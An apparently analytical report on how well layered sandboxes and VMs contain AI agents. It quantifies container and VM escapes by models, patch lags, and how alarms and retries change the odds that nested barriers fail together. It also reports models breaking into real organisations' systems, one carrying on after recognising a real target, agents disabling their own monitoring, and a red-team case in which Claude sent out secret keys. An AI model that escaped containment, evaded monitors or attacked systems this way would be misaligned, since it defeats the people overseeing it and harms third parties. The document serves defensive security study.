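The comparison covers seven protections in each of five products, for a total of 35 cells. Inspecting the running processes showed which protections were on. For those that were off, the products' source code showed what an operator would have to do to add them.

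| Product | On by default | Needs redeployment | Needs changes to source code | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Arrakis | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Daytona | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| microsandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

The skipped cells are all for SELinux, because the server used AppArmor and the two can't run together. Of the other 30, only 8 were on by default.

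Four of Daytona's five missing protections are absent because its code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode. This turns off the system-call filter and AppArmor, rules out user namespaces, and lifts the ban on gaining new privileges. The fifth, the process limit, is missing because Daytona offers no option to set it. The underlying container engine supports all seven protections, so the fault is in the code Daytona's developers wrote around it. Even the one protection Daytona does have is doubtful, because the container's first process runs without administrator powers but privileged mode would give them back to the program the sandbox then starts.

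Suppose a designer had estimated that each of those four protections stops nine attacks in ten. If they failed independently, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But the setting turns all four off, so they stop nothing, and β for this cause is 1. Testing them separately on another machine wouldn't expose the problem, because each works when it is on.

An operator may also believe that a layer is on when it isn't. For example, gVisor discards any AppArmor profile in the configuration it receives and gives no warning, so someone who asks Docker to apply a profile may not realize it is missing.

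None of the five products turned on AppArmor or user namespaces by default, and all five ran their engine as the host's administrator. gVisor gives up most of the administrator's powers, but the three microVM products keep all of them. An attacker who broke out of one of those VMs into the engine's process would start with those powers, except where a system-call filter restricted them. E2B's filter covers the whole engine and allows only 55 system calls, while microsandbox has no filter.

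The same researchers ran 28 checks on each product for information about the host that the sandbox should have hidden. E2B and microsandbox revealed nothing, Arrakis one item, gVisor two and Daytona ten. Most of Daytona's leaks come from sharing the host's kernel, through which the container can read details of the real machine's processor, memory and disks.

These results aren't a ranking. For gVisor, the protections are part of the isolation, while a microVM also has a hypervisor in front of them, so microsandbox's zero doesn't make it the weakest of the five. "Needs redeployment" means the researchers found a way to add the protection, not that they tried it, and they suspect some of the microVM products wouldn't run with user namespaces. They examined only default settings on one server and ran no attacks, so they could establish which layers were missing but not how well the others would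 withstand an attack.

In Anthropic's own products, hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor have been dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy its engineers had built themselves. Researchers have paid little attention to such failures. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that they almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

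Every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes that the policy's author is honest, and none deals with errors in the policy itself. Such errors seem to be common. One of the papers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had put on GitHub and found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Updates from the same source

The developers of the engines in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, partly because under coordinated disclosure developers hold back the announcement until the fix is ready. gVisor's developers fix flaws first and announce them much later. They released fixes for their four most recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public.

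How soon a fix reaches users depends mostly on the product built around the engine. In May 2026 the delays ranged from zero to well over a year:

| Product | State of the engine |
|---|---|
| gVisor | Current, no delay |
| Daytona, default installation | Current, through Docker |
| microsandbox | Updated every one to three months |
| E2B, self-hosted | Same version for 399 days |
| Arrakis | Same version for at least 471 days |
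| E2B, cloud service | Version not public |

Cloud Hypervisor's developers made 12 releases during Arrakis's 471 days, two of which fixed serious flaws. Arrakis missed them all because its installation script installs one fixed version and the project has no process for changing it. So Daytona gets its patches on time despite having the weakest isolation of the five products, while Arrakis, which uses a hypervisor, does not.

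Once a flaw is public, p for an unpatched layer can rise steeply, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. Layers that arrive in one bundle or wait for the same maintenance window are out of date during the same weeks, so delayed patching becomes a common cause of failure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tracked one engine per product, so their figures show how long a layer can stay exposed but not how often two are exposed together. The service that delivers software can itself be a shared dependency. For example, OpenAI's isolated test environment had its network access through an internally hosted package service.

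A low count of published flaws may only mean that few people have looked. libkrun, microsandbox's engine, had no published flaws in the two years, but its developers have no public programme of fuzzing (feeding software huge numbers of malformed inputs to find bugs). Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its flaw rate as unmeasured. Firecracker has the tightest system-call filter of the five, yet both of its flaws from that period could have let code affect the host. Both were in Firecracker's own code, and the filter only limits which system calls that code can make.

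### A network that was supposed to be off

People's beliefs about a system can also cause several layers to fail together. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models for the leading laboratories, typically asks a model to break into a fictional target on a simulated network. In 2026 some of its test environments had a working internet connection that the laboratories didn't know about, and models broke into the systems of real organisations.

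Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. It attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July.

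Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on July 29. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had meant to isolate an environment from the internet but misconfigured it, and the model needed no sophisticated escape. A Meta spokesperson also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May (Kerns, 2026).

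Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario in which internet access was on by mistake and the engineers had picked a company name that matched a real but little-known domain. Their usual background check had missed the match. Anthropic's account differs somewhat, since its three incidents came from three scenarios and only one involved the matching name. But the companies agree that the models got out through an open connection without having to defeat a barrier.

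Four large companies, each with its own security staff, all relied on the same evaluator to set up the environment, so they did not provide four separate chances to catch such a mistake.

Several defences within each test also depended on the network being closed. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual misuse filters to measure what a model can do, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment contains the model. The company says the filters would have blocked what the models did. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody was watching the logs closely enough to notice. Irregular says monitoring is hard because a hacking test fills the logs with suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong.

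The models' restraint partly depended on the same belief, because a model with good reason to think it is offline will tend to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic later put two newer models through a simulated copy of one incident. They took harmful actions less often than the original model, but still at rates that worried the company, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the surroundings really were simulated this time. The belief also doesn't explain everything. In the four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on, whereas a newer research model stopped once it realised this.

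Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular gives a similar figure of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These rates measure how often a model found and misused the connection, not how reliable the network isolation was. The affected environments had no network isolation, so that layer's p was 1. Someone who judged the isolation by how rarely harm occurred would have rated it highly and not noticed that it was missing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either.

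Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in July went wrong for a different reason. Staff knew that the network was open, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. But it hadn't told the models explicitly how they could use that access. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned activity on the live internet in 122 attempts. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

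## Attacks that crossed several boundaries in turn

The models in Irregular's tests left through a connection that nobody had closed. Other attackers have had to defeat working boundaries one after another, usually with an exploit chain, a sequence of flaws in which exploiting each one makes the next reachable or usable. People were building such chains long before AI models could.

### Chains built by people

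At the public Pwn2Own contest, researchers win money by demonstrating attacks on widely used software. In March 2017 a team from 360 Security began inside Microsoft's Edge browser, took over the Windows kernel, and then escaped the VMware virtual machine that contained both. Childs (2017), in *The Results*, calls this a first for the contest. The team used three flaws and won $105,000. The demonstration took 90 seconds, but the team would not say how long the research had taken.

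Each flaw was in a different component, and two companies had written the software, so no single bug opened all three boundaries. The common factor was an attacker skilled enough to breach each one.

The same team had tried a similar attack the day before, starting from Adobe Flash. The team used four flaws to take over Windows but did not complete the VMware escape, according to the contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2017). So the virtual machine stopped one of the team's two attempts. Outside a contest, attackers don't have to publish partial failures like this.

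The number of flaws in a chain is a poor guide to the number of layers it crossed. Another 2017 team needed three flaws to get from a guest to its host, one in the guest's kernel and two in VMware's software. Trend Micro, the organiser's parent company, reports that contestants at the May 2026 contest in Berlin used four flaws to leave Edge's sandbox. At the same event, a researcher used one flaw to break VMware's server hypervisor and run code in another customer's virtual machine (STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026)).

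Criminals and spies also chain flaws. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. Several of the attacks chained three or more flaws, but the paper doesn't give the share that did. The researchers also note that investigators recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only a fragment. Some attackers settled for access to a single application, which took fewer flaws and sometimes only one.

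Their findings on browser sandboxes bear more directly on whether layers fail together. All the sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 went through the operating system or hardware beneath the sandbox, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. An operator who counts the browser's sandbox and the operating system as two separate barriers is therefore partly counting the operating system twice.

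### What a chain leaves open

A successful chain proves that someone can pass the whole stack. It says very little about φ, the correlation between the layers' failures.

Suppose 1,000 attackers face two layers, each of which would stop 90% of them. If the layers fail independently, 100 attackers pass the inner layer and 10 of those also pass the outer one. If the layers' failures are correlated with φ = 0.5, 55 pass both. Successful chains can be reported in either case. Telling the cases apart requires the number of attackers who passed the inner layer but were stopped by the outer one, which hardly anyone publishes. That number is 90 in the first case and 45 in the second.

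Even that would not be quite enough, because attackers who fail at the inner layer never reach the outer one. Someone would also have to test the outer layer separately against all the same attackers, including those the inner layer stopped.

Experiments could supply these figures, but few have been done. Of the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed, six test whether agents can escape or subvert their boundaries, or will run code known to be risky. One of the six covers container escape in detail.

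### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. Each test runs a container inside a virtual machine (VM), with a secret text stored in the VM but outside the container. The model gets a command line in the container, usually with administrator rights, and succeeds if it submits the text. The VM acts as the container's host and protects the real machine if the model escapes the container.

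The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. They told the model that it was in a container and should escape, but not what the weakness was. The 18 tasks cover three levels of a container stack:

- orchestration, the software that manages many containers (4 tasks)
- the runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings (8 tasks)
- the kernel that the container shares with its host (6 tasks)

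A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, with 1 meaning under ten minutes and 5 meaning one to two hours. Each model had five attempts at each task. Models could use 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt in the first round, and newer models could use 100 million in a later round.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
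| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

(The last three percentages are calculated from the published counts of failures.)

In the first round, the largest models usually succeeded at difficulty levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve careless settings. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved anything at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar, and success grew by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled.

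Some of the low scores reflect unwillingness as well as inability. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out, and it often asked for authorisation to continue.

Within two months of publication, Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. This measure is more generous than the share of successful attempts, and Mythos Preview had forty times the first round's budget, so the comparison with Opus 4.5 exaggerates the difference between the models, but the change is still large. The five hardest tasks, which no model had solved in the first round, are spread across the orchestration and kernel levels. A stronger attacker with more resources was the common cause of failure at both levels.

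In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox crashed and could not run further commands. The other new models often crashed theirs too. Of 75 such crashes, 18 took down the surrounding VM as well as the container, typically after an attack on the kernel that the two share. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure rather than an escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. A crash still matters to an operator who also needs the machine to stay up.

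### Routes the designers had not planned

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes. In two, the model logged in to the VM from inside the container, using default credentials that came with the tool that had built the VM, so it didn't have to break the container. In the other two, an old kernel chosen for one flaw also contained another that was easier to exploit. The researchers closed each route and read the records of successful escapes to look for more.

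The two logins are a real case where a key to the outer system was available from the inner one. Testing the container and the VM separately for software flaws would not have revealed this. Security specialists built this environment to test isolation, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* acknowledges that sandboxes can have gaps "even when designed by security-conscious teams".

Models took unplanned routes in a much larger benchmark too. ExploitGym contains 898 repaired flaws from widely used software, and gives the model one flaw at a time to turn into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured the target's secret 226 times within a two-hour limit, 157 times using the intended flaw and 69 times some other way. The test ran with some of the targets' standard defences switched off,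 so the totals are a poor estimate of success against defended software.

### From planted weaknesses to real containers

SandboxEscapeBench measures how often a model escapes when a weakness is present. To get a real container's failure probability, p, an operator has to multiply that rate by the chance that the container has such a weakness. If one container in twenty has one, and the model exploits it 80% of the time, p is 4%. The benchmark gives no estimate for a carefully configured and fully patched container.

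Some of the planted weaknesses are common. One of the easiest tasks, rated at under ten minutes, uses a container in privileged mode, which is Daytona's default.

Nobody was watching for intrusions during the tests, and the models had no need to be stealthy. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as the likelihood of a breach in a defended system. But the agents they used were fairly simple, with no web search or memory between sessions, and better-equipped agents might do better.

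The benchmark also leaves out escapes from the hypervisor. Each task has one boundary to cross, so the success rates don't give the probability that a container and the VM around it both fail. Multiplying them by an assumed escape rate for the VM would give that probability only if the two layers fail independently, which is the point in question.

### A second barrier inside the browser

Cheng and colleagues also describe ExploitBench, which comes closer to measuring barriers one after another. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. V8 has its own sandbox, meant to prevent an attacker from using a bug in how it handles a page's data to reach the rest of the process. The benchmark gives the model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then scores how far the model gets.

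Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards controlling memory inside the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did in more than half of the 41 cases. Across two versions of the test, it took full control of the process in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did in 2 of 41 cases with its developer's own supporting software.

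The second barrier, the sandbox, stopped nearly all the earlier attackers who reached it, but fewer than half the attacks by a later, better attacker. A measurement taken a few months earlier would have shown a failure rate near zero. The sandbox stayed the same, and its failure probability p rose because the attacker was better.

Full control of that process is comparable to taking over one browser tab, which the operating system still confines. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview went further, writing a browser attack that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's inner sandbox and the operating system's. This is the clearest published case of an AI-built chain that crosses nested boundaries, but it is a single success, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts failed.

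### One virtual machine, three rounds

Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises treating hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum and running containers inside it. In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits tested how well an ordinary VM isolates what runs inside it.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an experiment that the newsletter tl;dr sec attributes to Artem Dinaburg. He had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, and told it to escape a VM on his own Linux computer and read a file on the host. The VM used QEMU, which supplies a guest's virtual devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as the hypervisor. After each round, he fixed what the agent had exploited and let it try again.

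| Round | State of the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | As Dinaburg normally ran it | One kernel flaw, public for a few weeks | The host froze after about an hour |
| Second | Kernel updated | Two flaws in the VM's networking library, both already repaired by its developers | Escape |
| Third | QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source, with unneeded features removed | Three previously unknown flaws and one that his kernel's supplier had not yet repaired | Escape |

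Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but counting the first is generous because the attack froze the machine before the agent could read the file. Dinaburg has no doubt that the attack would have worked with more revision. That's a reasonable guess given the next two rounds, but he didn't test it.

The agent worked for about twelve hours with almost no guidance. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when the agent froze it. He gives the twelve-hour figure while describing how the agent persisted through the last round, but tl;dr sec reports it as the total for all three rounds.

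Of the four flaws in the final chain, one was in QEMU, two were in KVM and one was in the networking library. Together these components make up a single isolation layer, so the longest chain in the experiment crossed one boundary, while the 2017 contest team crossed three with three flaws. The test is strong evidence that p for an ordinary VM can be high against this kind of attacker. It is much weaker evidence about a stack, because the agent faced no second layer apart from some protections on the host.

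### Obstacles that held

In the third round, one of those host protections did stop an attack, the only time in the experiment that an outer layer held after an attack had got past the inner one. The agent used the VM's network connection to reach a print service on the host, which had a known flaw not yet patched on Dinaburg's system. Exploiting the flaw would have let the agent overwrite files as the host's administrator. The protection that stopped it was AppArmor, which none of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's five sandboxes turned on by default. AppArmor blocked access to the locations the agent needed, so the agent had to look for another way.

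Removing features also helped. The VM ran without a display, so the agent couldn't reach a flaw it had found in QEMU's graphics code. It could use another QEMU flaw only to crash the VM's software, and exploiting a third flaw, in the networking library, was less reliable than the route the agent eventually took.

The agent also tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor. Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's defences against such attacks, leaving that route undefended, but the attack failed because the data it recovered was too unreliable.

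Dinaburg then ran the agent against Firecracker, a microVM. The agent again froze the machine by exploiting more flaws in the Linux kernel, but it did not escape. He considers Firecracker a much harder target but says the agent might have succeeded with more time. In April 2026 AWS announced a fix for a flaw in Firecracker itself that could have let an administrator inside a guest crash Firecracker and, under additional conditions, perhaps run code on the host.

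Replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes QEMU's code and the networking library from the attacker's reach, but both VMs use the host kernel. The final attack chain against QEMU used kernel flaws, and kernel flaws also caused the freeze with Firecracker.

### How far one machine generalises

Dinaburg tested one computer and reports one result for each configuration. He also hardened the target after every round, so the three rounds can't be combined into a success rate. They show that a capable agent found another way out after each repair, on a system that started with many weaknesses.

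The age of that system matters most in the first two rounds. Dinaburg runs an older release of Debian Linux because he values stability, and many of its components lacked fixes that their developers had already made. Faster updates would have removed the flaws used in the second round and probably one of the four used in the third. The agent would then have had to find a substitute for that one, but the other three would have remained.

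The disabled processor defences matter less, because the attack that depended on them failed and was not part of the final chain.

It is harder to tell how much the agent gained from starting outside the VM. It ran on the host and logged in to the guest to work. Dinaburg chose this setup because he expected escape attempts to crash the VM, and he reasoned that he could check any final attack for cheating. That check can rule out that the agent simply read the file from the host, but it can't show how much the agent learned there about the host's software, which would have helped it choose which flaws to try. The setup isn't unusual. Anthropic's Cowork also runs its agent from the host, though a commercial product has more reason to limit what the agent can see there.

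Starting outside also let the agent continue after a mistake crashed the machine, once a person had restarted it. In SandboxEscapeBench, a crashed sandbox ended the attempt. In a data centre, a host that froze every few hours would attract attention, unless staff blamed faulty hardware.

Dinaburg and SandboxEscapeBench both told the models to escape, so their results measure ability. An agent on an ordinary assignment would first need a reason to try.

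Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, sums up the lesson of the Trail of Bits test as "It won't work", which is broader than the experiment supports. Trail of Bits limits its conclusion to off-the-shelf VMs, and the microVM held for as long as the agent attacked it.

### Repair as the answer

Others draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence, because a given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws and defenders can use the same models to find and fix them first. *Who Grades the Agent?*, a November 2026 paper on tests for coding agents, acknowledges that agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines. It still trusts both kinds of boundary, on the assumption that programmes such as OpenAI's Patch the Planet will get the flaws fixed.

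The experiment partly supports this view. Before any repairs, the agent needed about an hour and one published flaw to freeze the host. By the last round, it needed a long search and four flaws, three of them new. Dinaburg was himself working under Patch the Planet, and Trail of Bits reported the new flaws to the developers.

But in each of the last two rounds, the agent used a flaw that developers had fixed without recognising it as a security problem, so the fix had not reached Dinaburg's system. Such fixes are public, and an attacker who can read source code can work out what they were for. When Trail of Bits published its account, two of the four flaws in the final chain had no fix.

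Repair also lowers each layer's failure probability p, and so the chance that the layers fail together, but it doesn't necessarily lower φ, the correlation between their failures. The same φ raises the chance of joint failure by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. Patching can therefore make a stack safer while widening the ratio between its actual risk and the risk its owner calculated by assuming independence.

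Abdollahi and colleagues, writing in the same month as *Who Grades the Agent?*, make the opposite assumption, that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its VM. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping it, and ask which protections could still work. These assumptions are safer for an operator whose patches arrive late.

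## How learning about each layer changes the arithmetic

When the agent in the Trail of Bits experiment froze the host, Dinaburg restarted the machine and the agent carried on with what it already knew. The multiplication argument assumes instead that an attacker who fails has to start again from nothing. Elementary probability can show how much this difference matters, even for layers that share no flaw and fail independently.

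### A million tries or three hundred

Suppose each of three layers yields to one try in a hundred (p = 0.01), a try succeeds only if it beats all three at once, and a failed try reveals nothing about how far the attacker got. Each try then succeeds with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so the attacker needs a million tries on average.

Now suppose the attacker can tell when it has broken through a layer and can continue from there. It needs 100 tries on average for each layer, or 300 in all, because the tries add instead of multiplying. For n layers, the average is 1/pⁿ tries in the first case and n/p in the second. A fourth layer therefore raises the average from 1 million to 100 million tries in the first case, but only from 300 to 400 in the second.

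A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions works the same way. If the lock gives no feedback until all three dials are right, a thief may have to try a million combinations. If each dial clicks at the correct number, the thief needs at most 300 tries. Many attempts in SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar. At that price, an attacker would pay up to $1 million to get through three such layers without feedback on each one, and up to $300 with it.

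An attacker needs fewer attempts only if it can keep its progress. If it goes back to the first layer after every failure, with no better idea of how to pass it, it still needs about a million fresh starts, even if it knows which layer stopped it each time. It can keep its progress by holding its position or by remembering a method that works. Software flaws often give the same result every time, so an attacker who has found one may get back through that layer at once, even after the machine is wiped and it has lost its position.

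This changes which improvements are worth making. If each layer fails in 1% of tries and failure rates multiply, adding two layers to the first is as good as making the first 10,000 times more reliable. If the tries needed for each layer add up instead, the two extra layers raise the attacker's average from 100 tries to 300, while making the original layer ten times more reliable raises it to 1,000. The strongest layer can account for nearly all of the total. If one layer fails once in 10,000 tries and two others each fail once in 100, the attacker needs 10,200 tries on average, 10,000 of them for the strongest layer.

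### When a failed try can end the run

The figure of 300 assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing except another try. Let d be the probability that a failed try ends the run, for example because someone notices it and shuts the agent down. On each try, the attacker passes the layer with probability p, fails and loses the run with probability (1−p)d, or fails and gets to try again. The chance q of eventually passing the layer is therefore

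q = p + (1−p)(1−d)q

which gives

q = p / (p + (1−p)d)

The chance of passing three such layers in one run is q³. With p still at 1%, the results are:

| Chance that a failed try ends the run (d) | Passing one layer (q) | Passing three layers (q³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% | 13% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.0008% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.0001% |

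If failed attempts have no consequences, a patient attacker always gets through, and extra layers only delay it. If every failure ends the run, the attacker's chance is the original one in a million. Between these extremes, the more likely a failure is to end the run, the closer the attacker's chance gets to the product of the layers' failure rates. Each layer divides that chance by roughly 1 + d/p. With d at 5%, that is a factor of about six per layer, whereas an operator who multiplies the failure rates expects a factor of a hundred.

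An alarm good enough against one attacker may be poor against a better one, because the ratio of d to p matters. If p rises from 1% to 10% and d stays at 5%, the chance of passing all three layers rises from 0.5% to 33%. The alarm would have to end 55% of failed tries to bring that chance back to 0.5%.

A check can also stop an action without ending the run. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the agent's actions automatically, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they take effect. If the agent can then try something else, the check lowers p but leaves d at zero.

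An alarm counts towards d only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. If half of all failed tries raise an alert, staff investigate one alert in five, and half of those investigations end the run, then d is 5%. If staff investigate one alert in ten instead, the chance of passing three layers rises about fivefold, to 2.4%.

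Operators can't end the run at every failure, because honest agents routinely run into errors too. Even if each error had only a 5% chance of ending the run, an agent that hits 50 errors per job would finish only about 8% of its jobs. A useful alarm has to distinguish attempts to cross a boundary from ordinary errors such as missing files and mistyped commands.

Detection can also weaken. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the systems monitoring them during assigned tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

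### How the assumptions affect the result

The formula makes three assumptions that don't quite hold in practice: p stays constant, every layer has some flaw the attacker can find, and nothing the attacker learns at one layer helps at the next.

The formula assumes that p is constant, so it understates the danger when an attacker learns from failure and p rises. Even crossing off failed options helps. A thief trying a dial with 100 positions needs about 50 turns on average if he never repeats one, compared with 100 if he guesses at random. If learning raises p from 1% to 2% with d at 5%, the chance of passing three layers rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. But p can also fall during a run, because attackers tend to try their best ideas first and may run out of them. The formula then overstates the danger.

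Attackers can also practise on other systems, where failed attempts don't set off the real target's alarms. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report Anthropic published with the model) describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that looks for successful prompt injections. Shade at first found no attacks that worked on Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. In coding tasks, 7% of this version's attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended reasoning on, and 17% with it off.

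The value of d may also change during a run. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions. Learning them lowers d and again favours the attacker.

If a layer has no flaw that this attacker can find, more tries won't help the attacker get through it. Accounting for this improves the defender's estimated odds. Suppose each of three layers has a 50% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can find, independently of the others. Even with unlimited tries and no penalty for failing, the attacker would get through all three only 12.5% of the time.

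Given enough tries without penalty, an attacker gets through every layer it is able to pass, so the stack holds only if at least one layer is beyond its ability. The 12.5% assumes that the three layers' flaws are independent. A common cause, such as the same flaw in all three layers or an attacker skilled enough to find a flaw in each, could raise the figure to as much as 50%.

In computer simulations by Chen and colleagues, the two most effective strategies also left the attacker nothing to find. One was to reduce the number of vulnerabilities or keep working exploits from attackers. The other was to have each computer block every call and connection not explicitly authorised.

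The calculation assumes that the attacker carries no knowledge from one layer to the next, and dropping that assumption favours the attacker. Suppose what it learns at the first layer raises p to 10% at the second, and what it learns there raises p to 50% at the third. With d at 5%, the chance of passing all three is then 11% instead of 0.5%. If the attacker can also carry knowledge from one run to the next, even a d of 100% doesn't erase what it has learned.

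If each run has a 0.5% chance of success, even an attacker who carries nothing over from one run to the next has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs. An operator who ends a suspicious run but lets the same attacker start another therefore makes failure less of a setback for the attacker than the formula suggests.

### Repeated attacks on AI models

The measurements we have of repeated attempts come from prompt injection tests, which measure a model's own resistance, not that of an isolation layer. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.7, at least one of 100 adaptive attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. The figure would be 9.5% if the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success.

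This test, which covers 19 scenarios, is only loosely adaptive. Gray Swan chose the attacks from an existing pool that human testers had built against earlier models, picking ones that had worked on several of those models. The testers had adapted the attacks to the earlier models but not to Opus 4.7's responses, so the figures are better evidence about repetition than about learning.

Rounding could also explain the gap between 5–6% and 9.5%. If the true success rate on one attempt were 0.06%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 5.8%. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative for its latest models, and says the results at such low rates are noisy.

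The results are clearer for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives prompt injection success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives results on a newer benchmark that allows up to 15 attempts. The last column below shows the success rate expected if attempts were independent.

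| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Attackers succeeded less often than independence predicts in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is much wider at 100 attempts than at ten. This would happen if some scenarios were harder than others. For example, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, attackers would succeed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixes of difficulty would also fit, but a single success rate for every scenario would not.

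Shade's results on Opus 5 show the unevenness. In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. All of these successes, around 15, were in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about nine scenarios. In coding tests, 0.56% of attempts succeeded and Shade broke 13 of 40 scenarios, about half as many as equally likely successes would have broken.

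In an even more extreme case, during an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions that looked routine. Claude sent secret keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. The exercise is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's benchmarks, which hide the instructions in outside material, but it shows that an average success rate can be a poor guide to how often a particular attack will succeed.

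Uneven difficulty lowers the success rate of repeated attempts, which looks like good news for defenders. But it's the same variation that, in Eckhardt and Lee's model, makes separately built layers fail together more often. In Shade's 14 scenarios, the one weak scenario yielded to about 7.6% of attempts. Imagine adding a second barrier with the same success rates, including the same weak scenario, that otherwise fails independently:

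| | All 14 scenarios equally hard | One weak scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt beats one barrier | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| At least one of 200 attempts beats one barrier | 66% | 7% |
| One attempt beats both barriers | 0.003% | 0.04% |

Concentrating the failures in one scenario cuts the success rate of repeated attempts by a factor of nine and raises the joint failure rate by a factor of 14. An operator who sees that attackers gain little from persistence should therefore be more wary of multiplying the two layers' failure rates to estimate joint failure, unless there is evidence that the second layer is strong where the first is weak.

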